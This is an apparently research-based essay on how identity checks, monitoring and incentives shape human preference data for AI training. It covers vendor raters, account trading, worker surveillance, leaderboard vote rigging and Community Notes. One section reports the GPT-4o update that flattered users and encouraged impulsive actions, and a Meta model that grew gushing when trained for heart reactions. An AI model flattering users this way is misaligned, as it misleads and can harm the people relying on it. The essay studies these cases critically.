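Following people who contributed both before and after a new rule helps separate changes in behaviour from changes in who is contributing. *Anonymity and Online Commenting* (Fredheim, Moore and Naughton, 2015), an earlier analysis of the *Huffington Post*'s first rule change, found that the quality of these people's comments improved, so the departure of the worst offenders was not the whole explanation.

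Those people may have become more careful because their accounts were now harder to replace. But they may also have written better comments because the discussion around them had improved. Fredheim and colleagues call this a "broken windows" effect, after the theory that visible disorder encourages more disorder.

Hill and Shaw's account holders are a useful comparison because they were just as identifiable after the switch as before it. Their reverted edits fell by 55% and their other edits by 37%, so the share of their edits that people reverted fell by a little under a third. Chance could explain the difference between the two declines. If the difference is real, accountability cannot be the cause. Account holders may have quarrelled less with outsiders, or there may have been fewer people around to revert their edits.

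Contributors to both the wikis and the comment sections could see and respond to what others wrote. Preference raters usually work alone and never see one another's votes. A stricter identity rule would therefore not give them better contributors to interact with, and losing casual raters would not leave the regulars with less to do. The effects on who takes part and on enforcement are more likely to apply to preference rating.

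## Paid preference raters at AI laboratories and data vendors

Preference raters, unlike most people who edit a wiki or comment on the news, are paid by a company that normally knows their legal names, can monitor their work and can cut off their income. The public knows nothing about them, and the AI laboratory that uses their votes may not know much more. The laboratories' own papers describe several rating projects from 2019 to 2023 in some detail, but most of the evidence on the much larger operations of 2025 and 2026 comes from journalists, internal documents and the raters themselves.

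### Small teams that the researchers knew

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise articles, using 60,000 comparisons from raters at the data vendor Scale AI. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the articles. Raters liked these summaries, but the researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb. Copied sentences are at least accurate, which a rater in a hurry can easily confirm.

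OpenAI supervised raters much more closely in its next summarisation project. Its researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and kept measuring how often raters agreed with them (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). Raters chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time. Two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so raters had little room to improve on this measure.

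For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the chat room and added a screening test, in which applicants flagged sensitive content, ranked responses and answered delicate requests. They looked for applicants who agreed with the researchers on about 75% of the flags and rankings. They also hired a second group without the test to help evaluate the finished models. The unscreened raters agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened ones. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so this isn't a fair trial of screening, but it gives no sign that the test made raters more consistent.

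Anthropic interfered less with its raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues chose crowd workers largely by spot-checking their writing, because they expected good writers to be good judges too. They let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not remove anyone for disagreeing. They later found that workers and researchers had agreed only about 63% of the time.

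In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course re-rate 720 of Anthropic's pairs, with two people judging each pair. The raters' agreement rate looks low partly because they had a third option, "no preference".

| Project | Who the researchers compared | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Rater and researcher | 77% |
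| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Two researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two screened raters | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two unscreened raters | 77% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Rater and researcher | 63% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Two students with three options | 59% |

Close supervision may not be the reason agreement was higher at OpenAI (77%) than at Anthropic (63%). OpenAI's raters compared short summaries, which is probably easier than comparing replies in an open conversation, as Anthropic's raters did. OpenAI also trained its raters to share the researchers' standards, which Anthropic deliberately did not do.

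Agreement rates also can't separate carelessness from differences in taste. InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate would result if every rater read carefully and raters split 84 to 16 on a typical pair of responses. It would also result if attentive raters always agreed, but each rater paid attention to only two-thirds of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

Some of the disagreement between raters may come from individual raters being inconsistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the better response in each pair and also scored each response separately from 1 to 5. On 12% of pairs, a student's scores favoured one response and the same student's direct choice favoured the other. One student's scores conflicted with a different student's choice on 19% of pairs. The students had an hour of training and were known to whoever ran the project because they were working for a course, but their judgements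 were still not always consistent.

### What laboratories have disclosed since

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four tests that Meta set for applicants, one of which required them to agree with Meta's staff on more than 26 of 31 questions about the quality of responses. This test selects for shared taste as well as care. An applicant who shares the staff's view on 90% of such questions would pass about 81% of the time, compared with only 23% for an equally careful applicant who shares it on 80%.

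According to Lambert, Nvidia's HelpSteer series contains the largest human preference datasets that a developer has recently released for its models. Nvidia's raters wrote a short reason for their choices, a form of process accountability. Nvidia excluded the votes that differed most from the rest, so its agreement rates are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Reports on the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026 seldom give even the number of raters, let alone how the company chose them, what it paid them or how often they agreed.

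Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, wrote in 2025 that quality control relied on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts, and that the engineers who receive the data usually treat it as the gold standard.

Laboratories disclose little about preference data partly because they buy much of it from vendors, whose standard terms often forbid them to publish it. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The laboratory expects to discard more of the early batches and hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

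The laboratory can reject a batch or refuse to renew the vendor's contract, but it has little direct control over individual raters. Supervising them is the vendor's job, and there are now far too many to manage through a shared chat room. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) cited an internal document showing that projects for OpenAI could involve more than ten thousand.

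### How vendors check who is rating

Scale AI runs Outlier, a platform where freelancers write prompts, rank chatbot responses and correct them. Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), a statement by noyb, an Austrian privacy group that has filed complaints against the company. New workers give Outlier their address, phone number, identity document and tax details. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), Scale's privacy policy also allows the company and its contractors to collect selfies and audio or video recordings at sign-up and periodically afterwards to verify identity and skills.

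Mercor, a rival that specialises in professionals, uses an AI to interview applicants. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who train AI, follows a writer who goes by Katya. After an interview with an AI called Melvin, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

The best-paid work requires credentials. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. A British doctoral student without that kind of specialist qualification got $15 an hour from Outlier in late 2024. This gap gives people a reason to invent qualifications, so vendors have to check them.

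Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a June 2025 investigation of the data vendor Scale AI by the business magazine Inc. According to internal documents, Scale's supposedly expert programme for Google received large amounts of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager said that customers asked for people with particular degrees but nobody verified them. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid, and that some who were caught came back. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers.

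Both accounts could be partly true. A filter can remove most gibberish before delivery because it is easy to spot. The filter is much less likely to catch an unqualified person's plausible vote on a physics question, because that vote looks the same as an expert's.

### Sold and shared accounts

An identity check at sign-up establishes who opened an account, but someone else may use it later. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes a trade in verified accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier pays according to local wages, so people in poorer countries want accounts from richer ones. Some buy an account, while others work through the owner's account and split the pay.

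The reporters posed as an account owner willing to give a worker 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya responded, and one said he already had an arrangement with someone in Canada who gave him half. Another said the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters also tried to buy an account, but the seller took $100, asked for another $50 and delivered nothing. These exchanges show that a market for accounts exists, but not how many of Outlier's raters use it.

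AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure who was doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said in a statement that everyone must pass identity verification before starting, and that it looks for suspicious behaviour and promptly investigates the accounts it flags. A worker in Germany said the company had recently begun banning many more people.

People who rent an account aren't necessarily careless. The Kenyan with the Canadian account said that staying on the platform was all about the quality of one's work, and he stood to lose a good income. The price of a replacement account can also discourage careless work, like the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's theory of cheap pseudonyms. In the earlier example, a rater gained $30 by skimping for a week, so paying $70 for a new account after each ban would lose them money, but only if the vendor reliably catches careless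 work.

The trade in rater accounts especially distorts what the vendor believes about its raters. If three people share an account, its quality score is an average that doesn't describe any of them. If a developer wants to know how Spaniards react to a response, votes cast by people in Nairobi under a Spanish name will mislead it, however careful those people are.

### Monitoring the person at the keyboard

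Vendors can counter account-sharing by repeatedly checking workers' identities and monitoring how they work, but these measures are more intrusive. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, each on behalf of an individual worker. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints concern tracking tools on workers' devices, repeated face checks, and requests for personal data that the company allegedly never answered. The French complaint alleges that one tool recorded cursor movements and typing. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when they became public.

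Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", EconoTimes reports, and said it discloses its practices and obtains workers' consent. It said it uses such tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A separate program that records time and screen activity runs only on some projects, and workers opt in and switch it on themselves.

People buy and sell accounts, so fraud prevention is a real need. But that need explains a face check better than it explains sending data to LinkedIn, one of the companies whose trackers the complaints name.

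A vendor's records can also expose its raters by accident. In 2025 Business Insider found that outsiders could open many of Scale's working documents. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that these included spreadsheets that labelled contractors as "high quality" or as "cheating", and a list of people whom the company had "mistakenly banned". Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from its systems. The lists were in effect a publicly readable reputation system, and the people on them had no obvious way to see or correct their entries.

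### Removing people who use AI, and missing a saboteur

During the Google programme, Scale's supervisors were advised to use a detection program to look for machine-written text. An internal document that Cox obtained shows that by 2026 reviewers on OpenAI projects were forbidden to use detectors, which it describes as unreliable. They were told to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. Contractors said the signs of machine-written text include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast completion.

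Contractors told Cox that using AI was the quickest way to lose the job and that many people had used it. Mercor, which employed two of them, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. One contractor who admitted using AI had felt no joy in the work and wanted "a little boost".

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, said they sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst response to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and arithmetic mostly supports them. If careful raters prefer A by 80 to 20 and one rater in a hundred has the opposite preference, A's share only falls to 79.4%. For InstructGPT, however, most comparisons came from a single rater, so there was no second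 vote that could have revealed sabotage in them.

Golden questions should catch consistent sabotage more easily than boredom, because someone who always picks the worse response gets almost none of them right. Occasional sabotage is much harder to find. In this case, the vendor presumably knew the rater's name, but that didn't help.

### Pay, time limits and secrecy

For *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 contractors on four continents working for Outlier and its competitors. People with grievances may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the interviews can't show how common each problem is. Still, workers in several countries independently described much the same conditions.

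Training, meetings and waiting were mostly unpaid. The British student on $15 an hour spent 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training over three months, so they averaged $11.25 an hour. Workers put their real hourly pay at around $4 in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. The article also cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, who were unpaid for about 34% of their time on their platform.

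Time limits discourage careful work more directly. Outlier used an on-screen timer, and a worker who needed longer had to give up the task or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, anyone who ran out of overtime got nothing. Suppose a task pays $15 and reading everything properly brings a one-in-five chance of running out of time and earning nothing. Careful work then pays $12 on average, while skimming pays the full $15.

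Fortune (2023) reported that Google contractors without specific expertise had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws, sometimes within three minutes. A rater who reads 250 words a minute would need two minutes to read two 250-word responses, leaving one minute to check whether a dose is safe. One contractor said people were "scared, stressed, underpaid" and did not know what was going on.

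Many raters don't know whose model they are training. Outlier gives its clients and projects code names, and a worker told AlgorithmWatch that workers were strictly forbidden to discuss their suspicions about the client. Katya's managers at Mercor referred only to "the client". Her first project stopped two days after she joined, and the company cancelled it a few days later. Another offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Like most of the workers in the ifeng.com (凤凰网) feature, she asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation.

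A rater in India compared pairs of responses for Outlier for about three days and earned between $20 and $30. While he was waiting for the money, Outlier suspended his account and emailed him that he had breached its policy. He told AlgorithmWatch that he got no proper explanation and no pay. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT contractors a voluntary survey, and the 19 who answered generally enjoyed the task and thought the pay was fair. The contractors were a small group who could ask the researchers questions directly, and the roughly half who did not reply may have been less satisfied.

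### Answers aimed at the checker

The vendor can demand explanations from raters, reject their work and close their accounts. Raters often can't find out who rejected their work or why, let alone penalize the reviewer for a bad rejection. The reviewer's opinion therefore matters more to them than their own, or even the client's.

Suppose a rater earns $1 for comparing two responses, A and B, and thinks A is better but suspects the reviewer prefers B. The rater guesses that the reviewer will reject a vote for A 5% of the time and a vote for B 1% of the time, and that one rejection in 20 leads to removal from the platform. If losing the account would cost $2,000 in future income, voting honestly for A instead of B has an expected cost of 0.04 × 0.05 × $2,000, or $4, which is four times the pay for the comparison. Even a lenient reviewer can create this incentive if the account is valuable and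 removal is hard to reverse.

When the client is kept secret, raters don't know what the data is for, so they can't work out what would be useful and have only the reviewer's reactions to go on.

Raters can also change their behaviour just to look honest. According to the document that Cox obtained, reviewers should not explain why they suspect someone of using AI, because cheats could then hide it more easily. Disguising golden questions makes sense for the same reason. But contractors discuss the signs of AI use, and a fast, honest rater who hears about them may leave each task open for an extra five minutes before submitting it, so the records overstate the care the rater took.

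A vendor that doesn't tell raters why it removed them also hides its reviewers' mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and reviewers catch 80 of them but wrongly suspect 5% of the other 900, they will remove 125 people, of whom 45 did nothing wrong. Appeals could reinstate some of those 45. Without them, the vendor loses careful raters and never finds out how accurate its reviewers are.

### Workers who rated requesters

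*Turkopticon* (2013) describes a website and browser extension that let workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk hold requesters accountable. Irani and Silberman built it after workers told them about unexplained rejections and requesters who never replied. Workers rated each requester on communication, generosity and promptness of pay, and fairness in approving or rejecting work. The extension showed these ratings beside the requester's name while other workers were choosing tasks. Amazon's own system scored only the workers, through their approval ratings.

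In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020) tested the value of workers' ratings of requesters. Working for requesters with good reputations paid about 40% more per hour, because the tasks took less time and rejections were rarer. In a separate experiment, requesters with good reputations attracted workers faster and received work that was no worse, but the experiment did not find that the work was more careful. The ratings therefore gave workers useful information and gave requesters a reason to behave well, but the case for such a system rests more on fairness and recruitment than on quality.

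Preference raters at a vendor would find Turkopticon hard to copy. It works because workers can see who posted a task and choose another. A rater who knows a client only by a code name can't warn others about that client, and a confidentiality agreement may bar the rater from discussing the project at all. Raters could still score the vendor, or individual reviewers identified by number. Letting raters score reviewers' explanations could help a vendor notice a reviewer who rejects good work. Raters would need protection from retaliation for their scores, and reviewers might respond by approving everything.

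### European rules on monitoring and suspension

The European Union has made some of this accountability compulsory through the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which aims to improve working conditions and the protection of personal data in platform work. It took effect on 1 December 2024. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2831*, 2024).

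Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. According to a summary by the legal news site Lexgo, they may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect personal data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. They also may not use biometric data to find out who somebody is by searching a database. They can still check that a face matches the one on the account if data protection law otherwise allows it, so the directive does not settle noyb's complaint about repeated face checks.

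The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system supported the decision, the platform must give the worker written reasons, and the worker can ask for a review. The platform then has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correcting it is impossible.

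These rules would have given the suspended rater in India a reason and a reply if he had been working in Europe. Vendors could still catch cheats, because they could tell a rater which tasks they believe a chatbot completed without listing every clue that led to the suspicion. A more serious gap is that the duty to give written reasons may not apply when a reviewer removes someone purely on personal judgment, without any automated help. OpenAI's reviewers were told to avoid detection software, which could put some removals in that category, though a system that flags unusually fast work would probably bring them back within the rules.

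The directive covers platforms that use automated monitoring or decision-making to organise paid work by individuals in the EU, wherever the company is based. It applies to online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides. Its rules on data and suspension protect self-employed people as well as employees, so an Outlier rater in Vienna should qualify even though Scale is American and treats its raters as independent contractors. Raters in Britain, India or Kenya are not covered, even if they work through a Spanish account.

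## Public votes, product feedback and volunteer raters

Developers also collect preference data from unpaid people, including visitors to public comparison sites, chatbot users who press a thumbs-up button and volunteers on open projects. These contributors cannot lose wages for careless work and can leave whenever they like, so strict rules may drive them away, as compulsory accounts did on some wikis.

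### Votes on a public leaderboard

The best-known comparison site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed AI models, votes for the better response and then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, people can vote as often as they like, but only votes they cast before seeing the names count towards the public ranking. The site converts the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of formula that reward models use.

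Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. Arena also lets developers test unreleased models under code names and gives them conversation data to help improve those models. Visitors can therefore affect a model's reputation through their votes and the next model's behavior through their conversations.

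Visitors don't have to justify their votes. Random clicks seldom change the order of the models, but a small share of dishonest votes can, because neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often almost equally good. If honest voters prefer the top model to the second one 52% of the time, the order flips once dishonest votes for the second make up about 4% of the votes between them.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) added dishonest votes to a copy of the site's records to estimate how many it would take to change a model's rank. Moving one of the top five models by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, depending on the model and the direction. The leading model had 14,514 genuine votes, and 557 dishonest ones were enough to push it into second place. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. *Improving Your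 Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) ran a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes and also found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank.

Neither project touched the live site, and its operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempts. A few hundred votes among 1.7 million would probably do much less damage to a reward model trained on all of them than to the leaderboard, where a small change in one model's rating can change its rank.

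### Making dishonest votes expensive

A site can make manipulation more expensive by requiring a login and by limiting how much each account can do. If an attacker needs N rounds of prompting and voting, each account allows m rounds, and an account costs c, then the accounts cost

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil \times c$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. N is much larger than the number of dishonest votes, because the site picks models at random and most rounds don't include the one the attacker cares about. In the simulation, 696 useful votes took about 45,000 rounds.

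Requiring a login and limiting the rounds per account work much better together than separately. Suppose each account costs $3 because it needs a phone number. Without a limit, the attacker needs only one account and pays $3. With a limit of 100 rounds but free accounts, the attacker needs 450 accounts and pays nothing for them. With both, the attacker pays $1,350. A limit of ten rounds would raise this to $13,500 but would also shut out the site's most enthusiastic honest users.

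*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* calls authentication the most effective way to raise the price of an account. Most honest visitors already have an email address or phone number, so logging in takes them little effort. But the paper warns that people may use the site differently if they no longer feel anonymous. For example, they might stop asking about embarrassing subjects, and the votes would cover a narrower range of conversations.

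Once a site can link a person's votes, it can also look for suspicious patterns. The paper proposes a statistical test that flags people whose votes would be very unlikely if they shared ordinary users' preferences. The test catches crude manipulation, but it can also flag honest people with unusual taste, and it becomes more likely to do so as they cast more votes. No defence would stop an attacker who could afford to hire many people to cast genuine-looking votes.

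### When sincere users reward flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour more agreeable responses. OpenAI did not separate the effects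 of the changes, so the clicks may have been only part of the cause.

A new signal can change which response training favours, even with a small weight. Suppose the main signal scores a frank response at 0.70 and a flattering one at 0.66, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.40 and 0.60. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the weight, the totals are 0.640 for the frank response and 0.648 for the flattering one, so training favours the flattering response instead of the frank one.

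Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test specifically for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The users may have been honest. Someone who presses thumbs-up because they enjoyed a flattering response is accurately reporting that they enjoyed it. A login, a voting record or a golden question might catch an unaccountable visitor who clicks without reading or votes for a friend's product, but verifying the flattered user's identity would only confirm that a real person liked the response.

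Developers instead need to change what they ask or how they use the answers. They could ask users a week later whether the advice turned out well, or give quick reactions less weight. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. It later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users liked the model.

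### Training a model to earn hearts

In a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot responses would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. To test the effect of optimizing for this feedback, they then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside helpfulness and safety.

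In a live test with randomly assigned users, the version that gave hearts a small weight got 9.7% more of them than the version that gave them no weight, and the version with a larger weight got 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and the helpfulness score fell further at the larger weight. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Training too hard for hearts could also make a model repeat closing lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

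Users left a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often to say goodbye. The reward model treated every message without a heart as a negative example. Suppose a warm reply gets hearts from two readers in 1,000 and a plain one from only one. The reward model would learn that the warm reply is twice as likely to get a heart, although at least 998 of every 1,000 readers expressed no opinion.

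Users also rarely give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for properly declining a request. Han and colleagues had little success filtering out such examples and relied on the separate safety score to counteract them. New users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. But people may return to a chatbot because it is pleasant, so this doesn't show that its answers were good.

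Training on human votes does not necessarily teach a model to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

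*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. The sycophancy arose mainly before the models were trained on preferences. However, these models did not learn from live clicks in a product like ChatGPT, so the result doesn't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause in the GPT-4o case.

Researchers often measure sycophancy by how frequently a model changes its answer after a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this measure depends on both how strongly the user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model initially held its answer. The later stages of training affect that initial firmness much more, which may partly explain why studies disagree about where sycophancy comes from.

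### Points and peer review at OpenAssistant

Volunteers who join a project under a lasting username have more of a reputation to protect than someone who clicks a heart icon. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers built a public dataset for training chatbots. They wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, labelled one another's messages and ranked competing replies. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

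Volunteers earned points for each task, with more for difficult ones. The points raised their level and their place on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Much of the reward depended on other volunteers' judgments. The writer of a reply could earn many extra points if others ranked it highly, or lose points if they voted it down or marked it as spam. The system automatically removed messages that several people flagged as spam.

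Moderators also had a private leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by how many negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received, so a small team could see whose work to check first.

Peer review seems to have removed some bad material. An automated detector rated deleted messages as more toxic than those that stayed, with an average obscenity score of about 2.0% for deleted messages and 0.6% for the rest. These scores don't show how carefully people ranked replies. Volunteers can fairly easily judge whether a reply is rude or useful, but they can check someone else's ranking mainly by comparing it with their own.

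The points did not get volunteers to do enough of the less popular work. So many volunteers wanted to write opening prompts that the project had to choose among them by lottery. Of its 66,497 conversations, 52,159 were still a single prompt waiting for a reply. A vendor can assign paid raters to the tasks it needs done.

A small number of "power users" also produced a significant share of the dataset. The volunteers completed about 46 tasks each on average, but that average is consistent with a very uneven split. For example, if 100 enthusiasts had done 2,000 tasks each, fewer than 1% of the volunteers would have produced almost a third of the work. Leaderboards may encourage this imbalance, since they reward people for doing more than everyone else.

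Kilcher and colleagues warn that the most active annotators' values are probably over-represented. They also report that 89.1% of annotators were male and the median age was 26. These figures seem to come from a survey on the project's chat server that only 270 people answered, so they describe the most active annotators better than the whole group. A lasting username at least lets a project see how much each user contributed and limit how many of one user's rankings it uses.

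The paper suggests several improvements for open projects. Experienced volunteers could get first choice of the more engaging tasks, which would reward them without money. Giving people a random Wikipedia page to talk about could keep their personal interests from dominating the conversations. Kilcher and colleagues also planned to collect rankings of their own model's responses. Their reward models had brought less consistent improvement than OpenAI's had for InstructGPT, and the researchers suspect this is partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people rather than by the model.

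### How Community Notes contributors earn influence

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X), makes a contributor's influence depend on their record. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. To join, they need a verified phone number, at least six months on the platform and no record of breaking its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026).

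Each contributor then works under an alias. Contributors in the pilot overwhelmingly preferred this, and the Social Science Research Council reports that the preference was strongest among women and Black contributors. Twitter hoped that aliases would make people more comfortable criticising their own political side. At the same time, it introduced profile pages where readers could see everything an alias had contributed (Engadget, *Twitter adds aliases to protect contributors to its Birdwatch fact check program*). The public can't see which account is behind an alias, but the platform can.

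New contributors can rate notes but not write them. Twitter explained that they start with a "Rating Impact" score of zero and earn points by reliably telling helpful notes from unhelpful ones. At five points they can write notes, but they can lose this right if others repeatedly find their notes unhelpful. A rating counts towards the score only if the contributor made it before the note's result appeared, so nobody can earn points by copying the result.

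BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes the Community Notes team as saying that this requirement raised the average quality of notes so much that the team extended it to existing contributors. The team gave no figures. The rule could have worked by teaching newcomers, motivating them or keeping out people who would not bother to earn five points.

The score rewards people for predicting the group's verdict, which tempts them to lie about their own opinions, just as paying raters to agree does. But contributors choose which notes to rate, so someone with an unpopular opinion can stay silent instead of lying, though their opinion then goes unrecorded.

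### Counting agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes does not publish a note just because most raters like it. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula at the centre of the system, which predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The term μ is a general average, i_u is how generous the rater usually is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the viewpoint the note appeals to. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms. X generally shows a note to everyone only if its i_n is above 0.40.

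The software estimates all these numbers together from the pattern of ratings. Nobody asks contributors about their politics, but the viewpoint scale still usually matches political orientation. The method works only if the software can link each person's ratings to one another, so fully anonymous votes would not be enough.

Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −0.5, 20 have a viewpoint of +0.5, μ is 0.2, and all the raters are equally generous. This example leaves out the adjustment that the real system makes to avoid extreme scores.

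| Note | Helpful votes from the 80 | Helpful votes from the 20 | Overall support | Helpfulness score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with one side | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0.3 |
| Popular with both sides | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.5 |

The first note wins a simple vote, but the formula attributes much of its support to the raters' viewpoint, so its score falls short of 0.40. The second note passes. A large group of like-minded people therefore cannot publish a note just by outnumbering everyone else.

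This rule suits a note that everyone will see. It would be a poor way to find out what different groups of users want from a chatbot, because by design it gives low scores to responses that only one group likes.

### What gets through and what gets blocked

The notes that X publishes seem to be good. One medical study found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and other studies found that posts spread less after getting a note. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) summarise this research in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes, but some of the studies they cite are by outside researchers.

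These studies provide little evidence about good notes that are never published. By January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes, of which only 7.9% had "helpful" status and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Some of the rest were surely bad or unnecessary, and many had too few ratings. But *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the formula on more than 15,000 simulated datasets and found that, under reasonable assumptions about bias, the formula failed to publish many helpful notes.

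Blocking a note may be easier than promoting one, because a hostile group only has to make the note look one-sided. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its own posts. About a day later, the note lost its "helpful" status, though it isn't certain that the subscribers caused the change. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other.

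Selvam and colleagues examined the opposite danger, that a small group could make a bad note look as if both sides support it. They estimated that, among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could raise as many as 10.7% above the threshold. They tested only the central formula on past data. X has other safeguards, such as looking for accounts that rate suspiciously alike and checking whether a note's score depends on the most active 0.1% of raters.

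The main cost of such an attempt is the accounts. Each needs a phone number at about $3 a month, so ten accounts cost about $30 for a month, and casting the votes adds about 50 cents. Phone verification therefore deters casual cheats but not someone with a modest budget.

X has since added a check that compares a note's overall score with its score among people X asked to rate it. If the two differ too much, the note can't gain "helpful" status. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X asked a random 1% of contributors, a group would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from about $30 to $3,000. Contributors can still rate whatever they like and don't have to reveal more about themselves. Data vendors that assign pairs to their raters already have much of this protection, because raters can't choose which pairs to influence.

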